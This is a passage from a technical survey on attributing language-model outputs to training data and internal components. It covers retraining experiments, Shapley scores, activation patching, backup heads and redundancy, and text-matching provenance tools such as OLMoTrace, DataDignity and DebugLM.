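For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, so the corresponding scores would be 0.85 and 0.96. Noise therefore explains little of the low scores on GPT-2. Averaging the estimates helps more. EK-FAC scored 0.464 in this study when Vary and colleagues combined ten models.

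The largest models in these retraining experiments have about 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned one of them on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biological hazards, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 per cent raised the test loss by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10 per cent raised it by 0.003. This shows that the top tokens matter as a group, but not that each one matters. Researchers have also computed influence functions for a model with 52 billion parameters, but they cannot retrain a model that large hundreds of times to check the results.

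All these tests used short fine-tuning runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a complete training run from scratch, for a model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from web text and worked problems. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 45 per cent of the attribution scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative kept every attribution score finite, but the datamodeling score was then only about 0.2, not significantly better than chance. Within windows of 100 steps, on a model with 152 million parameters, the datamodeling scores were between 0.86 and 0.99.

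Even the accurate scores applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the original ones (at most 0.09). The patterns for whole types of data did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues then continued training without one type of data at a time and tested the model on 200 new problems.

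| Data removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal explanations | 144 |
| Program code | 139 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have deprived the model of practice with the format as well as the arithmetic. The result still supports attributing the behaviour to groups of examples rather than single ones, as did the result for mislabelled images in the previous section.

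### Shapley scores from one training run

Computing exact Shapley values for training examples would require retraining on every subset of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) replaces this game over the whole training run with a smaller game for each training step. The players are the examples in the batch, and the value of a subset is how much it reduces the loss on chosen validation data. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

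For a small training step, the reduction in validation loss is roughly the sum of separate contributions from the examples. Each contribution is the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the validation gradient. When contributions add up like this, each example's Shapley value is its own contribution, so no subsets have to be tried. A second-order version also includes interactions between examples in the batch. On GPT-2, the first-order version took about as long as normal training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

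These scores differ from the Shapley values of retraining, which average over all possible orders of adding the data, because a training run has only one order. If 40 documents state the same fact, the model learns it from the early ones, which get most of the credit, while the later ones get little because the loss is already low. The Shapley values of retraining would give all 40 the same credit.

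The method also needs the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A developer who wants to explain an unexpected output usually sees it only after training has finished, and would then have to repeat the run or replay it from saved states.

### What a flip means when training is random

The logistic regressions of Yang and colleagues have a single best solution, so retraining on the same data gives the same prediction, and any flip is due to the removal. A neural network retrained on the same data can give a different answer. If an output appears in 60 per cent of training runs on the full data, a new run has a 40 per cent chance of not producing it. So one retrained model that doesn't produce the output is weak evidence that the removed examples caused the output.

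If the analyst fixes the random choices in training, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution, a flip and a contingency set are both exactly defined for that run. For a claim about many runs, let q(S) be the share of training runs on the data S that produce the output, and count the output as present when q(S) is at least τ. Removing a contingency set must then leave this share at or above τ, and removing the example as well must bring it below τ.

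These approaches can give different responsibilities. Suppose half of all runs learn an answer only from document a, and the other half only from document b.

| Question | Responsibility of a |
|---|---|
| Why did this model give the answer? | 1 in half of the runs, 0 in the others |
| Why do at least 60 per cent of models give it? | 1 |
| Why do at least 50 per cent of models give it? | 1/2 |

Averaging the first row over the runs also gives 1/2. This average is blame as Chockler and Halpern define it, with the possible training runs as the possible situations. Computing it doesn't require the threshold τ, but it requires a contingency set for every run, and a set that works in one run may not work in another.

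In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the whole distribution of outputs across training runs with and without an example. They measure the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the overall distance between the two distributions. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution changed the mean only modestly but made the outputs vary far more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. An example can be a cause even if removing it leaves the mean unchanged. For instance, every run might give a token a probability of 0.7 before the removal, while afterwards half the runs give it 0.95 and half give it 0.45. The mean is still 0.7, but if the output counts as present only when its probability is above 0.5, it is now absent from half of the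 models.

*f-INE* (2025) defines influence through a statistical test between two such distributions, because the examples selected by scores from single runs change each time. The same instability appears in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether the direction or the size of an output's gradient could identify the outputs that taught a model a behaviour. After a correction for fluency, only size did better than chance in one run, only direction did in another, and both did in a third.

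Removal is less clearly defined in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* explains that removing one training event changes what the learner does next, and therefore the data it later learns from. The analyst has to decide whether to keep the later data fixed or let the learner generate new data. Roy and Suciu's deletion rules settle a similar question for databases, but they rely on foreign keys, which a training run doesn't have.

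Testing for causes across runs requires many runs. A standard test needs about 170 runs with the example and 170 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between an output that appears in 60 per cent of runs and one that appears in 45 per cent. A search for a contingency set has to repeat this comparison for each set it tries.

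## Experiments that ablate model components

Ablating a component takes one forward pass, so researchers can run thousands of ablations with the compute needed for one training run. The parameters stay fixed, which avoids the randomness that complicates retraining. Interpreting the results is harder, because ablating a component that helped produce an output can leave that output unchanged.

### Activation patching

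Setting a component's activation to zero can give later layers a value they never normally receive. Activation patching avoids this by copying in the component's activation from a different prompt. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with the choice between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
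2. Run it on "The manager" and record the difference between the logits of "is" and "are". A logit is the score that the model converts into a token's probability, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the tokens.
3. Run it on "The manager" again with the saved activation in place of the component's own. The change in the logit difference is the component's indirect effect.

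This procedure, called noising, tests whether the model needs the component. Denoising instead puts the component's activation from "The manager" into a run on "The managers" and tests whether that alone moves the output towards "is".

Replacing activations with their averages, like setting them to zero, can create a combination that no input produces. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre of that circle.

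### Two heads that can supply the same name

Suppose a model answers "Mary", and two of its attention heads can supply that name. In a redundant pair, both heads supply it every time, though either would be enough. This is a case of overdetermination. In a backup pair, head 1 normally supplies the name, and head 2 supplies it only if head 1 fails, which is a case of preemption.

With either pair, ablating one head alone has an effect of 0 because the answer doesn't change, but ablating both removes the answer. Under the database definition, each head is an actual cause with the other as its contingency set, and each has responsibility 1/2. Equal responsibility is reasonable for the redundant pair, but in the backup pair it gives head 2 as much responsibility as head 1, although head 1 alone produced the answer.

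Halpern revised the general theory of causation again in 2015, and this version separates the two cases. As Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, set it out, a set of variables X is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

- The outcome occurred, and the variables in X had the values in question.
- The outcome disappears if X takes other values while some set W of other variables stays at the values it actually had.
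- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the backup pair, head 2's actual output is inactive. If we hold head 2 at that output and ablate head 1, the answer disappears, so head 1 is a cause. Head 2 is not a cause, because ablating it changes nothing while head 1 works. The two heads together fail the third condition, because head 1 is a cause alone. In the redundant pair, ablating either head while holding the other at its actual output preserves the answer, so neither head is a cause alone and the two form a joint cause.

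This reasoning needs one variable for whether head 2 is present and another for its output. Meliou and colleagues' definition has no variable for the output because it leaves out the causal network.

| Experiment | Redundant pair | Backup pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate head 1 | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Ablate head 2 | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Ablate both | Answer lost | Answer lost |
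| Ablate head 1, hold head 2 at its normal output | Answer stays | Answer lost |
| Ablate head 2, hold head 1 at its normal output | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Put head 1's normal output into a run without "Mary" in the prompt | Answer appears | Answer appears |
| Put head 2's normal output into such a run | Answer appears | No answer |

The database definition uses only the first three rows, which are identical for the two pairs. Both holding an output fixed and denoising distinguish the pairs.

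Halpern's definition still depends on which replacement values the analyst allows. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) shows this with a poisoning example. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could only have given a half or a full dose, Bob survives only if both women give less, so Jane is part of a joint cause. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing her action alone saves Bob, and Jane is no longer part of any cause. Zero and average ablation can differ in the same way. A strong head set to its average may still supply half of what is needed to produce the answer, and then a weaker head counts as part of the cause too.

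### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-studied backup heads are in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of cases. Their circuit for this task contains 26 heads, some of which detect that "John" occurs twice. "S-inhibition" heads then steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little, which they called "backup name movers", began to copy the name.

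*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. On its prompts, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits, or odds of about 13 to 1. Removing all three name movers lowered the lead only to 2.29, or about 10 to 1, and the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

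Gong and colleagues also ran the experiment that distinguishes the two pairs in the table. They removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs, which reduced the lead by another 0.57 logits. The backups' response therefore accounts for part of the behaviour. But the lead was still about 1.7, so the model chose the right name. If the outcome is treated as yes or no, this experiment doesn't establish that the name movers caused the model to choose "Mary", because something else also supports that choice.

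The same thing happens in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays. They measured each layer's importance first by converting its output directly into logits, and then by ablation, which replaces that output with its value on other prompts and lets the later layers recompute. Ablation should show a larger effect because it can also disrupt later layers, but its effect was smaller for most layers and prompts.

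The reason was that other layers compensated for the ablated one. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and the contribution of layer 20 rose. Some late layers of neurons that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. The compensation was partial, so ablation still reduced the score on average. The model was trained without dropout, a method that disables random components during training and could encourage redundancy.

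### Compensation without a switch

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating, or "backup", components are usually active all along, rather than switching on when another component fails. They usually oppose the component they later seem to replace, so ablating that component also removes the opposition.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the judgement. Instead of just deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their activation by degrees. A dose λ of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the judgement at each dose and fitted a straight line,

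contribution = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the signal from the main neurons falls. A component that switched on only after a failure would give a bent line. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 1/2 and −1/2 fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

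Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may be different for components in general. The line also fails at extreme doses. Still, the result changes what "held at its actual value" means in Halpern's definition, because a counterweight's actual value is active opposition rather than inactivity. The test itself works the same way.

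Counterweights also make the outcome non-monotone, meaning that removing more components can partly restore the answer. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 logits to the lead while the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 once it is ablated.

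### Evidence for simultaneous overdetermination

Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination, in which several active components would each be enough on their own. The closest evidence since then comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the connections, or edges, between components in GPT-2 small into three types. A component with an AND gate needs all its inputs, one with an OR gate needs any one of them, and one with an additive gate sums them.

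Noising finds AND edges but misses OR edges, because the remaining edge can still produce the output when one is removed. Denoising does the reverse. Both find additive edges, so comparing the edges each method finds separates the three types. On the task with Mary and John, removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect on the output, and the OR gates almost always joined attention heads with the same function.

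This gives better evidence than ablating whole heads does. Cutting an edge changes only what one component receives, so the other senders keep their normal outputs, and no dormant backup among them can switch on. If the receiver still has enough input, the other senders were already supplying it. However, components after the receiver could still compensate. The sorting also relies on keeping about the same number of edges in both lists, because otherwise additive edges can look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues make a good case that simultaneous overdetermination occurs at some connections in one small language model, but nobody has shown how common it is in large ones.

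Other experiments show redundancy without showing that any one component is sufficient. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit barely changed a language model's next-token predictions (by less than 0.001 nats) because training had spread each feature over many units. It proposes removing the feature's direction from all units at once. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers to reverse and sort sequences, not to model language. Ablating a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from ablating them individually.

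### What ablating sets recovers

The effect of ablating two heads together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction. For both the redundant pair and the backup pair, each separate effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is the whole effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version, which has an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and finding a smallest ablation set among them is NP-hard in general.

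Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set S that the analyst already considers important. They ablate every other head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing S, and rank the heads by

(size of u's effect without S) − (size of u's effect with S),

where the size is a weighted average of squared changes in the logits. In database terms, S is a proposed contingency set, and the score shows which heads become decisive once it is gone.

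They tested the method by removing the three name movers and trying to find the eight known backups among the remaining 141 heads. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
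| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Difference between the effects after and before | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads. The results are weaker beyond this circuit. In 12 tests on other groups of heads, the ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was just 0.12. In all eight other models tested, the method chose better additions to a circuit than random selection did, but it did better than taking the next most relevant heads in only five.

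Set ablation also shows that the eight backup heads do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 (the first number is the layer) have almost the same effect with or without the name movers, so they are not really backups. Head 10.2 is a backup, since its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 harms the right answer by 0.36 in the intact model and helps it by 0.24 after the removal.

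A linear model fitted to random ablations, like a datamodel, can also detect redundancy. But it uses only the results of deletions, so it gives every head in both the redundant pair and the backup pair a coefficient of 1/2 and cannot distinguish the two pairs. Some faster methods estimate each effect from gradients in the intact model. Chen and colleagues find that these methods miss every edge of an OR gate, because a small change to one input makes no difference while another input is sufficient.

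### States that single patches never reach

Patching one component at a time leaves some combinations of activations untested. Let a and b be the outputs of heads 1 and 2 in the backup pair, where 1 means the head supplies the name and 0 means it doesn't. Suppose that head 2 responds to head 1 so that b = 1 − a. The normal state is then (1, 0). Patching head 1 moves the state along the line b = 1 − a, as far as (0, 1). Patching head 2 moves it along the line a = 1. Neither line contains (0, 0), the state that identifies head 1 as the cause.

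Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, turn this gap into a general argument. Take any formula for how the output depends on a and b, and add the term

g = (a − 1)(b + a − 1).

This term is 0 everywhere on both lines and 1 at (0, 0). The old and new formulas therefore give the same result for any single patch but different results when head 1 is off and head 2 stays inactive, so no number of single patches can distinguish them.

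Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of components grows. If the candidate formulas are polynomials of degree 3 or less, a formula for two components has 10 coefficients. When components affect each other linearly, as here, single patches provide 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30 per cent of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71.4 per cent undetermined. If one component instead affects the next through a softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions, single patches leave no polynomial term hidden.

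In trained models, the states scatter around such lines, so single patches provide weak evidence rather than none. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. In 171 of them, the mean square of the hard-to-see term was more than ten times larger when both components were patched together. Joint patching could therefore detect such an interaction more easily, but this result doesn't show that the models contain one.

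Kadu and colleagues then tested directly whether altering an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small changes the effect of a name mover's output. They measured the effect of a fixed change in that output, altered the S-inhibition head, and measured the effect again. The effect differed by a median of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, so in this case the result of a single patch would have carried over to the altered model. They call the finding exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

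Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions nearby in the circuit. Two "negative name movers" lower the score of the right name, and ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halved this effect. But in that experiment the later heads could recompute their outputs. The two results are consistent if an S-inhibition head changes the outputs of later heads but barely changes how a given output affects the logits.

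### Algorithms that search for actual causes

Halpern's definition requires a search over both the variables to change and the variables to hold fixed. Reyd and colleagues approximate this search with beam search. Their algorithm tests interventions on the model, keeps a limited number that come closest to removing the outcome, and adds variables to those. It uses the minimality condition to skip sets that contain a cause it has already found. A second algorithm uses the structure of the causal network to split the search into smaller problems, and a third reduces the number of samples needed when the model is stochastic.

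They tested these algorithms on a benchmark system of adjustable size with yes-or-no variables, on versions of it with more values or with randomness, and on small randomly generated causal models. None of these was a neural network. A transformer can provide the information the search needs, since a forward pass with replaced activations shows whether the outcome still occurs, and the logit difference could show how close it is to changing. But when two heads are redundant, ablating either one alone leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the search would have no basis for keeping either head over an irrelevant one.

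*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) uses random sampling instead. It gives the example of a bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women without checking theirs. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender would not help, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her anyway. If we also hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender is the cause of the rejection.

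Their method draws many random choices of what to change and what to hold fixed, and averages the results into a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. The method gave the expected results in all ten checks on a small artificial model and continued to work on systems too large for an exact search. They also applied it to a simulated epidemic and to an automated valuation model that a company uses. But sampling can miss a cause that shows up in only a few rare choices, and finding it may take as much computation as trying every choice.

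### Dependence that does not pass along a chain

Besides redundancy, cancelling effects can cause ablation to miss a component. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, a head might activate a neuron that raises an answer's score, while lowering that score by the same amount through another route. Ablating the head would change the neuron's activation but not the output.

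Dependence does pass along the chain if every route from the first variable to the last runs through the middle one, and the first can set the middle one to any of its possible values. Mueller considers this unlikely for single neurons or heads, since each layer has many routes around any one of them.

Mueller's case study uses Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task made up of features, which are activation patterns that people can interpret. One feature in layer 3 promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to it, because the method kept only features that affected the final output. Mueller reran the method with this feature's activation as the target. The new circuit showed that the model builds the feature by detecting particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers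 in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2.

The new circuit also contained features for a citation format that happened to be common in the test prompts. A circuit that keeps every local dependence would therefore explain more of the computation but could be too large to understand.

### The objection that effects are graded and additive

Mueller considers the objection that these problems apply mainly to causes that are either present or absent, whereas the effects of components vary in degree and are often additive. Suppose "Mary" leads by 2 logits, and two heads contribute 1.5 each. Ablating one leaves a lead of 0.5, and ablating both leaves "Mary" behind by 1. The choice of name is therefore overdetermined, and each head has responsibility 1/2. But ablating either head alone reduces the lead by 1.5, so an analyst who measures logits would still notice its effect.

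Some of the evidence supports this view. Chen and colleagues found that additive gates contribute far more to the output than AND or OR gates. The connection that Kadu and colleagues tested is also at least approximately additive.

Mueller replies that graded effects can still saturate. If either of two neurons alone can bring a third close to its maximum activation, removing one of them barely lowers the third's activation. Effects can also cancel along a chain, whether or not they are graded. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cut-off, which again divides components into causes and non-causes.

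In GPT-2 small, the effects of attention heads can be far from additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising with denoising, which would give the same effect for each head if the heads' effects were additive. For name mover head 9.9, denoising gives an effect of 2.58 logits, the largest of all 144 heads, while noising gives 0.29 logits, the twelfth largest.

How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the prompts. Their rank correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. When three unrelated names replaced Mary and John, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The two methods showed practically no disagreement in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from program code to test circuit-finding methods, so success on those models is weak evidence about redundancy in trained ones.

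Patching in both directions is therefore a quick way to check whether a head's effect is additive for a given set of prompts, but it can miss interactions within a group. For head 10.2, the effects measured in the two directions differ by only 0.07 logits, although the head's effect grows sixfold when the name movers are removed.

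## Tracing an answer to documents with and without intervention

Retraining and ablation make a change and check whether the output changes too. Comparing a finished answer with the training documents and listing those that match takes less compute. The list shows where similar text exists, but the matching documents may or may not have caused the answer. That depends on information the comparison leaves out, such as how many other documents state the same fact and whether the model could have produced the answer without any of them.

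### Matching an answer to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool for the OLMo language models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the data amount to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
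2. Multiply together the overall frequencies of each stretch's tokens, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and to contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a search-engine formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

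The first step is fast because an index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The longest match for the text from any point in the answer is next to where that text would fall in the list, so the tool needs only one look-up per starting point. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the tool took 4.46 seconds.

The matches are exact, so the text is certainly in the training data. Liu and colleagues also had a human expert rate the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. These ratings measure relevance to the topic, not influence, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes or even as supporting evidence.

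One of the paper's examples shows why. An OLMo model solved a competition math problem, and the tool found the model's calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, word for word in the training data. A model that had learned the general formula could have written the same line without being trained on that document.

A document can also be the source of an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Such rankings are usually scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct document. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a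 rival method.

### Ranking invented articles

Real facts usually appear in so many documents that nobody knows which ones a model learned them from. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) therefore used invented facts in *DataDignity*. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine existing models further on these articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked them short questions that had not appeared in the training text.

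An attribution method is given the model's answer, and sometimes the question, and ranks the documents. It succeeds if its top ten include the article behind the question or a rewritten version that keeps the facts. To penalise methods that only match on topic, the benchmark includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and style but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. Some questions are also disguised, for example by putting them inside a role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

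| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel is a small network that learns from answers with known sources, using anti-documents as counterexamples. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the answer's tokens and the activations that each document produces when the model reads it. This comparison approximates the intervention of pushing the model's activations towards the document's and checking whether the answer becomes more likely. It concerns the effect of the document's content on the model as it is now, not the effect of having trained on the document. About 96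 per cent of the benefit of combining the two signals came from the text search.

Because the facts are invented, the model must have learned the answer from FakeWiki, but this doesn't show which version it learned from. If the original article and a paraphrase were each enough to teach the fact, removing only one of them would not change the answer. The benchmark doesn't test what happens when documents are removed, and Li and colleagues say that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

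### Training a model to name its sources

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report where its answers came from. The developer gives each dataset a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on every example in two forms, the original and a copy with a special marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. When someone later adds the marker to a prompt, the model gives an answer followed by a tag.

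Mo and colleagues tested DebugLM by training two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets and asking them new questions of the same kinds. A tag was correct if it named the dataset the question belonged to, and both models gave the correct tag about 96 per cent of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, which read only the answers, scored 98 and 99 per cent. On questions that combined two sources, DebugLM did better than the classifier, scoring 99.6 and 99.8 per cent against 95.8 and 94.5. For these questions, a trace counted as correct if both tags appeared somewhere in ten sampled answers.

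The classifier's score shows that recognising the type of question is enough to do well on the main test. The results for WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, show more clearly that a tag may not identify what caused an answer. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1 per cent of these questions correctly before the experiment and 78.2 per cent afterwards. It gave the WMDP tag every time, although removing the WMDP training data would probably have left most of those answers unchanged.

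A developer can also put a tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions linked to a chosen dataset. The models refused close to 100 per cent of the questions linked to that dataset and close to zero per cent of those linked to the others. But Mo and colleagues trained the models to refuse in this situation, so the result is further evidence that the models recognise the questions, and it doesn't show what they would do without the data.

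### How the traces compare with database provenance

DataDignity comes closest to why-provenance, which identifies sets of records, called witnesses, that are each enough to produce an answer. It comes close because every document it accepts as correct states the relevant fact by itself. However, Li and colleagues judge whether a document is sufficient from its content, whereas a database can check a witness by running the query on it.

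OLMoTrace is closer to where-provenance, but it only finds identical text, whereas a database system follows a value as the query copies it. In the travel portal, a text search for BayTours' phone number would also return any unrelated table that happened to contain the number.

DebugLM borrows the idea of eager provenance by attaching annotations in advance. A database engine passes annotations on by fixed rules, but a language model has to predict them and can get them wrong. When an answer has several annotations, they resemble lineage in its older sense, a plain list of contributors.

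### Passages that state a fact and passages that affect it

Researchers long tested attribution methods by checking whether the methods found text that states the fact in question. *TRAK* (2023), for example, uses the FTRACE-TREX benchmark, in which the correct sources are the encyclopedia abstracts that express the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the passages that state a fact are also the ones that affect the model.

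"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" examines how a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 365 million web passages, predicts 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located. The paper introduces TrackStar, a method related to influence functions, which ranks passages by how closely their gradients align with the gradient for the fact, after corrections that reduce the weight of components common to many examples. It measures the effect of a retrieved passage by training the finished model on that passage alone for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

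| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction more than twice as much. TrackStar's choices also had the larger effect in a smaller collection where the sentences stating each fact were known. Training on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52 per cent, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 per cent.

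Many of the influential passages made the answer more plausible without stating it. The top passage for the prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A passage about someone's birth in Amsterdam supported the prediction that the person's native language was Dutch. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for the prediction of the city where Cadillac was founded.

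However, an extra training step measures what a passage can still teach the finished model, which is different from the effect of removing the passage. A passage that taught the fact early in training may have little left to add. The test also favours methods like TrackStar, because gradients are designed to predict the effect of a small training step. In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, TrackStar's scores predicted the effects of actual removals poorly. The extra-step experiment therefore shows that whether a passage states a fact and how much it moves a prediction are different properties, but it doesn't show which passages the model's predictions depended on.

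Later work has traced part of the gap to the tests and the gradients. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that BM25 benefits from benchmarks in which the question and the correct passage share words. They replaced names in the training text, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a consistent false fact and the shared words disappeared. BM25 then found 24 to 31 per cent of the correct passages in its top 50, depending on the model, while a simple gradient method found 49 to 63 per cent. On the largest model, comparing internal activations, which uses no gradients, worked as well as the gradient method. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the top-ranked passages, and the planted false answers became less common.

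Yu and colleagues found that BM25 stayed accurate on their invented functions, whose unusual names make the right documents easy to find. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. In one document about a sorting rule, influence computed with the usual loss was highest on the names of the items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With their log-odds loss, influence was highest on the words stating the outcome, and the document rose to 12th. Some passages that state a fact may therefore rank low because of how the method computes influence, even if the model learned from them.

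*LoRIF* (2026) adds actual removals to the extra-step test. It selected 50 training examples at random and trained GPT-2 with and without each one, using 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. The attribution methods ranked in the same order as on the linear datamodeling score. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that influence methods often disagree because they estimate different things. A researcher has to specify the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and how training proceeds after the change. An extra step and a removal differ in both the change and the training that follows it.

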